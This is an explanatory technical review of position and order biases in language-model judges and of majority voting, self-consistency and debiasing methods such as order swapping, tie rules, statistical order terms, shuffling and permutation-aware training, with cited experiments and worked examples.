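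Even the ranking of judges by position bias depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first-listed reply's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges comparing chatbot replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 points and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Larger models and reasoning models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 exceeded the 5-point limit that the researchers had predicted it would meet, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within it at 3.8. On the advertisements, GPT-5.4 was off by only about 1 point and Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 14.

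A strong preference for one place in the list can also look like a preference about authorship. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed 27 runs in which models chose between model-written and human-written texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. When Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, order decided 72% of the items that contained its own product descriptions, against 26% of the others. A judge that always picks the same place gives each text half the wins, so this lowered Llama's apparent preference for its own descriptions from 83% to 63%, well below its preference for other models' descriptions. Among items that it decided the same way in both orders, the difference disappeared.

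The same variety appears when the listed items are scores instead of answers. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), judges rated a text by choosing one of five score descriptions, and the researchers rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all five places almost equally often. All the judges received the same prompts, so the layout alone cannot explain why some favored the first place and others the last. Reordering the score descriptions changed which candidate text scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts.

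### Long lists

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models with 5 to 160 options and found that they favoured early options more as lists grew. With 80 options, the choices of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini clustered near the front of the list, much as people favour options at the top of a printed card. The researchers then kept the wrong options fixed and moved the right one. Llama chose it less often the later it appeared, and this drop was larger in longer lists.

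A further experiment on Llama suggests how this happens. Lin and colleagues first gave Llama a list without the right answer and noted which wrong option it scored highest. They then inserted the right answer at different places in the list. The right answer usually displaced that wrong option when inserted early, but when inserted late it received less probability, and the wrong option more often remained the final choice. This looks like anchoring on an early candidate, although the model receives the whole list before it answers.

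Lin and colleagues found that longer lists of options lowered accuracy on every task, but prompt length explains only part of the drop. When they added 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding options, Llama's accuracy rose by 1.5 points on general questions and fell by 8.5 points on medical ones.

When there are ten options, being listed first can have only a slight effect. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten replies, each reflecting the values of a different world region. For nine of the ten regions, the replies that models chose had been listed first more often than an even 10% of the time, up to about 15.6%, but the effect was negligible by the usual statistical standard.

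### Close calls

The additive model predicts that order matters most when the answers are close in quality. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed a similar explanation after finding that GPT-4's accuracy on one logic task could range from about 84% to 97%, depending on how they arranged the options. One order-sensitive question asked what most items in retail stores are, even on sale, and offered both "overpriced" and "expensive". The researchers also asked the models whether more than one option could well be right, and the models answered yes in over 94% of the order-sensitive cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that tends to answer yes might have done so just as often for questions where order made no difference.

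Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the idea more directly by varying how similar the answers were. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare all 15 pairs per question in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows the share of pairs on which the judge's two verdicts differed.

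| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every answer in the hard set, so its result there is the closest this group of experiments comes to testing a model that judges between its own answers. Its inconsistency tripled, but so did that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written none of the answers, so authorship seems to have added little. When the researchers had a Qwen model write the hard set instead, the inconsistency of one judge they retested hardly changed, going from 38.8% to 38.6%.

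These rates reflect chance as well as position bias, because the judges ran at their default temperatures. A smaller test on 1,120 pairs had the same limitation and gave rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama3-8B. The human figures also include disagreement between people, since different annotators saw the two orders.

A position bias can stay the same size and still cause three times as many reversals. Take a judge that adds an order term of 0.6 to whichever answer comes second and then picks the higher total. Swapping the answers reverses the winner's identity only if the quality gap *q* is smaller than 0.6 in either direction. Suppose the gaps in a set of pairs follow a bell curve around zero. Then

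share of pairs decided by place = share with −0.6 < *q* < 0.6.

If the standard deviation of the gaps is 5, this share is about 10%. If the answers are more alike and the standard deviation is a third as large, 1.67, the share is about 28%. These numbers are invented, but the two shares are close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the two sets.

A model's own conflicting answers are likely to be close calls in this sense. They draw on the same knowledge and tend to be similar in style and length, so few surface differences separate them. Conflict is also a sign of uncertainty. In Reitich's counts, Llama's original answer was right in 88 of 91 cases (97%) when all four of its answers agreed, but in only 60 of 109 (55%) when they differed. A system that uses a selector only when answers conflict therefore sends it the cases in which place has the most influence.

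Two answers can look equally good when only one is correct. If one of two arithmetic solutions contains a slip, a judge can find it by recalculating, which makes the choice clear. In text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query, the software can run the candidate queries before anyone compares them. Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Replacing Training with Memory* that eight candidate queries typically produced only about two different results. Most of the queries were different ways of writing the same answers, which left only about two results to choose between.

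### Attention, distance and training

Researchers have proposed three sources for these preferences: the causal mask, the way models encode position, and the text they learn from. The mask lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically why this favours early text. Later tokens draw on early ones both directly and through the tokens in between, which already contain information from the early ones. This advantage grows from layer to layer.

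Three tokens and two layers are enough to see it. Let each token take an equal average of itself and everything before it. After one layer, the third token consists of one third of each. After two layers, the share of the first token in it is

1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 11/18,

or 61%. The second token contributes 28% and the third only 11%, although no layer preferred any token.

Real models also carry each token's existing content forward and add the new mixture to it, through a "residual connection". If half of each token's content is its own and half comes from the average, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the first and last tokens now outweigh the middle one. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive such U-shaped profiles for models in general. They propose that these profiles partly explain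 "lost in the middle", a known weakness in which models make poor use of information from the middle of a long prompt.

Position encodings, which mark where each token is, also favour recent text. Common schemes such as rotary encoding weaken the connection between tokens that are far apart, so within one layer they favour the text nearest to where the model writes its verdict. In a list, that is the last answer. Over many layers, this effect competes with the advantage the mask gives to earlier text. Which effect is stronger depends on the details, so the theory permits a preference for either the first or the last answer.

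The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, and the 2025 analysis also reproduced biases seen in real models. But the mathematics describes how much each position influences the model's internal state, not which answer a trained judge will pick. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over 80 options and Phi-4-mini attended more to the later ones, yet both chose mostly from the front of the list. Attention weights are an imperfect measure of influence, so this result doesn't refute the structural account, but it rules out the simple version in which a model picks whatever it attends to most. Architecture alone also can't easily explain why GPT-4o-mini's bias changed direction between tasks, since the architecture stayed the same.

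Training text might lead a model to favour option A for its letter rather than its place, because A is more common than D as a separate token in English text. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four places on a test for teachers. Some models were less likely to choose D, but each place always had the same letter, so the results don't show which was responsible.

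Two other experiments separated an answer's place in the list from its label, and in both, place mattered whether or not the labels did too. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model picked the best of several generated images. When two-character codes replaced the letters, it still chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread. Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering of their long lists, and the preference for the front persisted.

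Further training can reduce a model's preference for a place in the list. Before Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on people's choices between the sponsored versions, it matched those choices in 78% of the cases where people preferred version B and only 20% of those where they preferred version A. After training, the figures were 67% and 49%. The training data included every comparison in both orders, so neither letter nor place predicted which version people preferred. This result doesn't show that the original training text caused the preference. To test that, researchers would have to train the same architecture on texts that differ only in where the better option tends to appear.

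## Does majority voting escape order effects?

Majority voting makes the order of the answers irrelevant, because the count is the same whichever vote comes first. It does not protect against an error that all the votes share, which the prompt itself can cause. Order matters again when a system stops counting early or asks a model to read the answers instead of counting them.

### Sample, extract, count

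Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, the standard form of majority voting for language models, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The software sends the same question to the model several times at a temperature above zero, each time in a separate prompt. A small program extracts the final answer from each reply, for instance the first number after the words "The answer is", and throws the reasoning away. For every distinct answer *a*, it computes

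votes for *a* = number of replies whose extracted answer equals *a*,

and returns the answer with the most votes. Shuffling the replies leaves every total unchanged, so the order term *o* in the additive model is zero by construction. The terms for authorship and for the wording of a review request vanish too, because no model compares the answers. The price is that the count ignores how good each argument is.

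Majority voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school arithmetic from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues got almost the same result (74.1%) when they weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to that reply, because those probabilities were about equal. Agreement between samples therefore provided information missing from the model's probabilities.

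### Where order can return

When two answers tie for the most votes, the software needs another rule. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual one, which picks the tied answer that came first. With independent samples, this amounts to a random choice, since the first sample is no better on average than the last. If earlier answers can influence later ones, the same rule builds in a primacy effect.

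Stopping early can also make the result depend on order. Suppose five samples would give 12, 12, 15, 15 and 15, in that order. The full count returns 15, but a rule that stops at the first two matching answers returns 12. The order matters more when a system always runs one type of attempt first, as the solver in Land's (2026) *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* does. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Land's system began with eight attempts using text or code, and skipped the other 21 if those eight largely agreed. It stopped early on 37 of 167 test cases and was right on 36 of those. On the other one, the models applied a legend as in the examples, but the puzzle had inverted it. Land doubts that more attempts would have helped, though the system never ran the image-based ones on that case.

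Asking for all the answers in one conversation breaks the independence that voting relies on. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that prompting for several different answers at once produced worse answers than sampling them one at a time. Later answers may also repeat earlier ones. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemma never changed a visible answer unless an adviser opposed it, so five answers from such a conversation could be worth little more than one vote.

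In majority voting on a multiple-choice question, the options normally appear in the same order for every sample. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) measured how often models chose option A on a set of two-option questions where an unbiased model should choose it about half the time. GPT-4o chose it 50% of the time, GPT-3.5 76% and the small Qwen2.5-3B 21%. Voting can amplify such a preference. If a model has a 76% chance of choosing A regardless of which answer is correct, a vote of five samples chooses A 91% of the time. Varying the option order across samples would split those votes. *Hearing the Order* (2025) likens this kind of averaging over orders to self-consistency.

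### Five votes and a shared mistake

Suppose each of five independent samples has a 60% chance of being right, and the wrong ones all agree with each other, which is the hardest case for the vote. The majority is right if three, four or five samples are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

So five votes raise accuracy from 60% to 68%, and 101 votes would raise it to about 98%.

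Now suppose that one question in five misleads the model every time, so that all the samples give the same wrong answer, and that nothing changes on the other questions. A majority vote over five samples is then right in 0.8 × 68.3%, or about 55%, of cases, and adding more samples can't raise accuracy above 80%.

A bias that affects only some samples can still make a majority vote less accurate. If a leading phrase in the question lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 40%, the accuracy of a five-sample vote falls from 68% to 32%, nearly twice the drop for a single answer. This happens because voting makes the model's most likely answer more likely to win, whether that answer reflects the model's knowledge or the prompt's wording.

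### Voting with reasoning models

Majority voting has less room to improve the accuracy of newer models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, most from 2025, on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from past American law-school admission tests. Each model answered every question five times. The table also gives each model's score from a separate run with one answer per question.

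| Model | Separate single run | First of five | Vote of five | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 44.6% |

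The counts for GPT-5 only partly support Ku's conclusion that the strong models' errors are deterministic, with the same wrong answer typically appearing in all five samples. The first of GPT-5's five answers was wrong on about 28 questions. The vote corrected 18 of these without changing any right answers to wrong ones, so most of the errors did not appear in all five samples. But the vote beat a separate single run of GPT-5 by only 0.2 points, which suggests that the first answers were unusually inaccurate. About 10 errors remained after the vote, and more samples would probably not correct most of them.

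Majority voting corrected more answers for the two small models, but it also made more correct answers wrong. For the 7B model, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong. Shuffling the answer options had no significant effect on any model's accuracy. It changed whether the 7B model was right on 308 questions, but nearly as many answers changed in one direction as in the other. That model's five answers agree only 35% of the time, so many of its answers would change even without shuffling.

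### Asking a model to find the consensus

A program can take a majority vote on numerical answers by counting matches, but two summaries or essays almost never match exactly. For such cases, Chen and colleagues proposed *universal self-consistency*, which puts all the sampled answers into one prompt and asks the model that wrote them to pick the most consistent one. Because the model reads the answers in a particular order, position bias can affect its choice.

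Chen and colleagues tested this method in 2023 on Google's PaLM 2-L and on GPT-3.5, with eight samples per question. On grade-school arithmetic, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with this method and 90.4% with an ordinary majority vote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a majority vote was impossible, and the method raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%. With 16 samples, the arithmetic score fell, and the model's choices matched the majority vote less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model handled the longer prompt less well and counted imperfectly.

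To check for order effects, they shuffled the eight answers into five random orders. PaLM 2-L's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on grade-school arithmetic and 0.2 on harder mathematics, and they concluded that order had a minimal effect. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they reported only average accuracy, which can stay steady while many individual choices change, as happened in Reitich's reshuffling experiment. Ren and colleagues also reported only average accuracy. When they averaged PaLM-2's scores for its own answers over every possible order, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 58.3% to 58.9%.

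In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), a model saw a draft and four candidate answers for each of 97 problems. Reordering the candidates corrected seven wrong outcomes but made six correct ones wrong, so the number correct rose only from 56 to 57. The paper therefore does not call order irrelevant.

### Combining answers instead of choosing one

A model that reads the candidate solutions can return an answer that only one of them gave, or that none of them gave. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to read eight solutions by its untrained version and write a final one. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, a single solution was right 35.7% of the time and a majority vote of eight was right 45.9% of the time. When it read the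 eight solutions, the untrained model scored 44.9% and the trained model scored 50.0%.

Most of the advantage over voting came from problems where even the most common answer had few votes. Training only on cases where the majority was wrong gave 46.1%, hardly better than the vote, and adding some cases where the majority was right produced the full gain. Zhao and colleagues report no test of candidate order. Since they sampled the candidates independently, a fixed preference for one position should have lowered the model's reward during training, but they would have to reshuffle the candidates to check whether training removed it.

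Reading the candidates can also make a model less accurate. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave Qwen3-4B four of its own solutions to competition problems and compared its combined answer with a fresh attempt that saw none of them. The results depended on how many of the four were right.

| Right candidates | Reads all four | Fresh attempt | Vote of four |
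|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four candidates were wrong, seeing them cut the model's chance of success by 12 points. The model also wrote less, averaging about 1,700 tokens compared with 8,300 in a fresh attempt. Even solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by 16 points, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers in that condition matched a number from one of those solutions. A visible answer can evidently bias the model towards it even when it is irrelevant to the question.

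In the middle row, where one of the four answers was right, that answer could win the vote only if the other three all differed from one another, so every success in that row came from a four-way tie that the software settled alphabetically. The sample has only 60 problems, and the differences between voting and reading in the last row and between reading and a fresh attempt in the middle row were not statistically significant.

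Land's ARC-AGI-2 solver relies on a model's judgement for cases where the majority is wrong. It makes 29 attempts at each puzzle, 21 of them with GPT-5.2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, and each chooses two. These judges solved seven more of the 167 test cases than a vote would have. In one case, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer and eight gave another wrong answer, but the judges included the only correct attempt in their final two guesses. In 17 other cases, at least one attempt was right but the judges did not choose it.

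Land lists the order of the attempts as a known limitation because all three judges read them in the same fixed sequence. If GPT-5.2 favours a certain position in a list of that length, all three judges share the bias, and adding up their scores can't cancel it. This is the same shared-error problem, now among the judges. Shuffling the attempts separately for each judge would at least make the judges disagree when position determines their scores.

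### The last answer or the most frequent one

A reasoning model may reach several answers within one reply, and the software normally keeps the last one. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) tested whether voting would be more accurate. Seven open-weight models each wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The researchers cut the reasoning wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" signalled a new step, had the same model finish the solution from each cut, and took the most frequent answer. In one case the original reply ended with 50, but most of the continuations reached the correct answer, 96.

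The most frequent answer was usually at least as accurate as the last one. The largest gain was 13.3 points, or four of 30 problems, and the largest loss was two problems. Hammoud and colleagues write that they never saw a problem where the last answer was right and the most frequent one was wrong, but this must have happened wherever accuracy fell. They also found that answers varied more on problems where the last answer was wrong, so disagreement could be used as a warning of error.

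These gains don't show that models abandon right answers as they keep reasoning. The vote uses many continuations while the baseline uses a single reply, so the extra computation could explain the improvement. Each call was also limited to 8,192 new tokens, while Zhao and colleagues' small model needed over 10,000 on average for an AIME problem. Some of the original replies may have been cut off at the limit, which restarted for each continuation. A vote among the same number of independent solutions would have been a fairer comparison.

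The continuations aren't independent votes either, because they all contain the first step of the original reasoning and most contain much more of it. An early mistake can therefore pass into nearly all of them. Ties go to the earliest answer, which is no longer a random choice here.

### Voting after revision

Voting can also make self-correction safer. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models write eight solutions per problem. The model then continued, criticised and corrected each solution over four rounds, and the eight final answers went to a vote. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, this beat a vote over unrevised solutions for all four models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 79.0% to 81.6%, Llama-3.1-8B from 49.8% to 56.2% and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4% to 58.0%.

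Individual corrections were unreliable, but Bilal and colleagues argue that majority voting suppresses isolated harmful changes. Suppose, for example, that five solutions are all correct and each review has an independent 10% chance of making its solution wrong, which is about the harm rate in *MatSciBench*. The majority is then wrong only if at least three of the five reviews do harm, which happens 0.9% of the time.

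It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from correction. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 55.6% even without the criticism step, so most of its gain must have come from continuing and rewriting the solutions, and some may have come from answers becoming easier for the software to read. The procedure also takes 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for the plain vote, and the paper includes no comparison with a vote over fresh samples that uses the same total computation.

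The protection also depends on the errors in different reviews being independent. The model reviews every solution using the same request to find problems, and if that request leads the model to imagine the same fault in most of them, the wrong answer wins the vote.

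## Which remedies reduce these biases, and what do they cost?

Most remedies for biased judges address order effects. The simplest is to judge each pair in both orders, which takes one extra call. Others take several calls or a round of training. None of these remedies corrects bias from author labels or the wording of the request. Researchers have tested them mainly on judges that compare other systems' answers, so their effect on a model choosing between two of its own answers is less certain.

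### Averaging over both orders

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 in log-odds, and the judge's preferred position adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever answer is in it. A then wins 38% of the time when B is in that position (0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5) and 82% of the time when A is (0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5). An unbiased judge would choose A 62% of the time. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60%, which is slightly too low, while averaging the two log-odds gives 0.5, which corresponds to the correct 62%.

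The gap between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds grows with the bias. Claude Haiku 4.5's order term on summaries was about 4.7. With the same advantage of 0.5, A would win 1.5% of the time in one order and 99.5% in the other. The average probability would be 50.5%, which hides nearly all of A's advantage, but the average log-odds would still be 0.5. Both averages give the same winner for a single pair, but the choice between them matters when a system uses the result as a measure of confidence or builds a ranking from many comparisons. *DIAL* shows that, in general, assigning one score to each answer cannot reproduce the averaged probabilities.

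Averaging log-odds requires probabilities, but most language-model judges return only a verdict in words. A common shortcut is to read the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this shortcut overstated position bias in every condition they tested. Three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and using the first-token probabilities on those pairs anyway selected whichever response came first. The shortcut changed measured position bias by 42 points, yet it changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. A developer who relied on it could correct for a bias that the judge's full replies do not have.

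Some judges may not need the second call. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found position bias in every decision model it tested (models that return a probability instead of a written reply) but in none of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. Other tests of 2026 models have found many reversals, so this result is not conclusive. The choice of test pairs may explain some of the disagreement. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every pair of identical plain answers a tie in both orders, but order affected their verdicts when one answer included what looked like citations, a bias that a test using only identical answers would have missed.

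### Calling a reversed verdict a tie

When the judge gives its verdicts in words, the usual rule is to keep a verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise call a tie. In the example where a place is worth 1.0, if the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks A both times in 31% of cases, picks B both times in 11%, and reverses itself in the other 58%. A wins 73% of the kept verdicts regardless of the bias, because the order term cancels when we multiply A's odds in the two orders. The bias affects only how many verdicts are kept, which would be about 2% with Claude Haiku 4.5's order term.

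This is why a single swap says little when the bias exceeds the quality gap. Davidson and colleagues work through the problem with a slightly different model, in which each answer's score varies from call to call along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The preferred place adds β to the score. Then

chance that the better answer wins from the other place = Φ((gap − β)/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Take a gap of 2. If β is 0.5, the better answer wins from the unfavoured place 86% of the time, and if β is 2, it wins 50% of the time. If β is 5, it wins 1.7% of the time, and a swap almost always gives each answer one win. Two identical answers would give the same result. To see the better answer win once from the unfavoured place, an experimenter would need about 59 calls on average.

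A verdict that goes against the judge's usual bias is stronger evidence than one that goes with it. When Davidson and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, to identify its own answer among several, it usually picked the last option but was right more often when it picked the first. The bias grew with the combined length of the answers. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, it also depended on the number of options. The model showed no bias with two options but favoured the last with three or five.

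Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how the tie rule affects accuracy. Five models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, judged other systems' replies from two collections. In MT-Bench, the correct verdict is the one human raters chose, which may be a tie. In LLMBar, one reply is clearly better, though the other has some superficial appeal. The table shows the models' agreement with the human verdicts.

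| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The scoring explains much of the contrast. A tie can be the right verdict on MT-Bench, but it always counts as an error on LLMBar, where the rule can only withdraw verdicts. The judges did not get worse at telling good replies from bad ones. In a working system, the rule's drawback depends on what happens to the ties. Sending them to a person takes time, and defaulting to the first answer builds in a primacy effect.

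When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 reason step by step and score each reply on several criteria in both orders, its ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose to 69.5%. This still takes two calls, but the judge's output is longer. On LLMBar, however, one call with step-by-step reasoning scored 87.0%, while the two-call version scored 78.0%. For a task with clear right answers, these results favour reasoning over swapping if a developer can add only one.

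### Estimating the order effect

A developer who runs many comparisons does not have to reverse all of them. A statistical model can estimate a judge's order effect from part of the data and subtract it everywhere. *DIAL* gives each answer *i* a score *s*ᵢ and each judge an order term *b*, which is positive if the judge favours what comes first:

log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b* when *i* comes first,

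log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b* when *i* comes second.

To estimate *b*, the experimenter has to vary the order so that its effect can be separated from differences in quality. In principle, showing one pair in both orders is enough, because *b* is half the difference between an answer's log-odds when shown first and when shown second. Three answers can also be enough, without reversing any pair. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C and A before C, and the log-odds for the earlier answer are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.0. Without an order effect, the third figure would equal the sum of the first two, 3.0. That sum includes *b* twice and the third figure includes it once, so *b* = 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, and the true gaps are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Live reviews cannot provide this variation, because the answer written first is always shown first.

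*BayesJudge* uses a similar order term and also estimates how often two answers are about equally good. That estimate requires labels that allow ties, because if raters must choose, a split of 60% for A and 40% for B could mean either that nobody saw a tie or that 30% preferred A, 20% preferred B and half saw no difference.

Reversing a small share of comparisons can be enough to correct for order bias. *DIAL* tested five order-sensitive judges with only 5% of comparisons in the reverse order. Its rankings stayed stable, while those from a method that ignored order became markedly worse. But the task was to rank between 5 and 20 chatbots, each appearing in many comparisons. A system choosing between two answers to one question doesn't have that many comparisons, so it has to estimate the order effect from other questions and assume that it is the same for this one.

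That assumption can fail badly. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* estimated order terms for fifteen judges on short factual answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.05, practically zero. When judging summaries, the same model had chosen the later text almost regardless of content. A developer who subtracted the estimate for summaries from its verdicts on factual answers would have created a large bias where there was almost none.

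### Shuffling longer lists

Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, but eight calls are enough to put every answer in every position once if the first answer moves to the end after each call. This balances out a constant preference for a particular position, though most answers keep the same neighbours from one call to the next.

Jeong and colleagues use less compute to choose among eight database queries written by another model. Their software runs the queries, groups those that return the same result and puts the largest group first. It then shuffles only within groups, has the selector rank the list several times and averages the ranks. If the top two queries are too close, another model scores each one separately to break the tie. The researchers tested the method by giving it the same eight queries in two starting orders.

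| Method | Same query both times | Same query, and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| One ranking | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| Shuffling the whole list | 23.0% | 14.2% |
| Shuffling within groups | 29.0% | 19.2% |
| Shuffling within groups, with tie-break | 33.2% | 22.6% |

Even the full method picked a different query two thirds of the time, but this matters less because different queries often return the same data. Sorting probably accounts for some of the improvement. The software moves the largest group to the front whatever the starting order, so a selector that favours the front favours the same group both times. The order effect remains, but it now consistently supports the majority's answer.

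Shuffling alone left the selector's accuracy on 1,534 questions at 72.23%, the same as with one ranking. Adding the tie-break raised it to 72.62%, or six more correct answers. The full method increased the average number of selector calls per question from 0.71 to 2.97 (some questions need none) and input from about 3,300 tokens to 15,800. On these figures, shuffling is hard to justify by accuracy alone, but it may still be useful in a system that must give the same output every time.

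### Training a model to ignore order

Training a model to resist these biases takes extra computation once, beforehand, rather than at every judgement. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model writes several replies to each prompt and training strengthens those that score above that prompt's average. Standard GRPO gives no training signal when a model always picks the answer listed first. That choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, but each prompt shows only one order, so all the replies to it score the same and training has none to strengthen.

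Zheng and colleagues instead take the average over every order in which they present a question, so correct replies now score above the average and wrong ones below it. Their method also rewards choices that agree across orders and penalises those that do not. For pairs they use both orders. For four-option questions they use four rotations and the reversed list, so that an option does not always follow the same neighbour. The table shows how often each judge chose the same reply in both orders, followed by its accuracy.

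| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Order-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 25.2% / 59.6% | 80.6% / 75.7% | 88.0% / 77.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 34.8% / 35.0% | 56.1% / 48.2% | 58.3% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 83.4% / 78.5% | 90.6% / 81.0% | 91.6% / 81.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 62.1% / 55.4% | 74.2% / 61.4% | 75.2% / 59.4% |

Most of the gain in consistency came from ordinary GRPO, which rewards correct verdicts without specifically targeting order effects. The order-aware version usually added a few points. Much order sensitivity remained on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The trained Llama model gave the same verdict 79.0% of the time when only the letters attached to the replies changed, but 45.5% of the time when only their order changed. Choosing at random would give the same verdict 50% of the time.

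The trained model needs only one call per judgement, but training it requires access to its weights, which most users of commercial models don't have. Training on all 24 possible orders of four options, rather than on five of those orders, raised one test score from 75% to 77% but took nearly five times as much computation.

### What remains once order is gone

The additive model shows what two-order averaging leaves behind. The order term changes sign when the answers swap places, but the terms for authorship and wording do not if the labels and the request favour the same answer as before. The average of the two log-odds is therefore

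½[(*q* + *o* + *a* + *w*) + (*q* − *o* + *a* + *w*)] = *q* + *a* + *w*.

If the first answer is better (*q* = −1) and the request implies there was a mistake (*w* = 1), the sum is zero, so the judge is equally likely to choose either answer, even if the experimenter has balanced the order.

Removing author labels adds no overhead. If the labels have to stay, an experimenter can measure their effect by showing the same text under both labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* used a similar design to measure a bias towards elaborate answers. A judge compared a terse and an elaborate version of each answer, so that quality cancelled out.

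The effect of wording is harder to cancel. Using one request that leans towards changing the answer and another that leans towards keeping it could in principle work, but it requires another call, and the two effects would have to be equally strong. In Zhang's experiment with five instructions, both kinds of request lowered accuracy.

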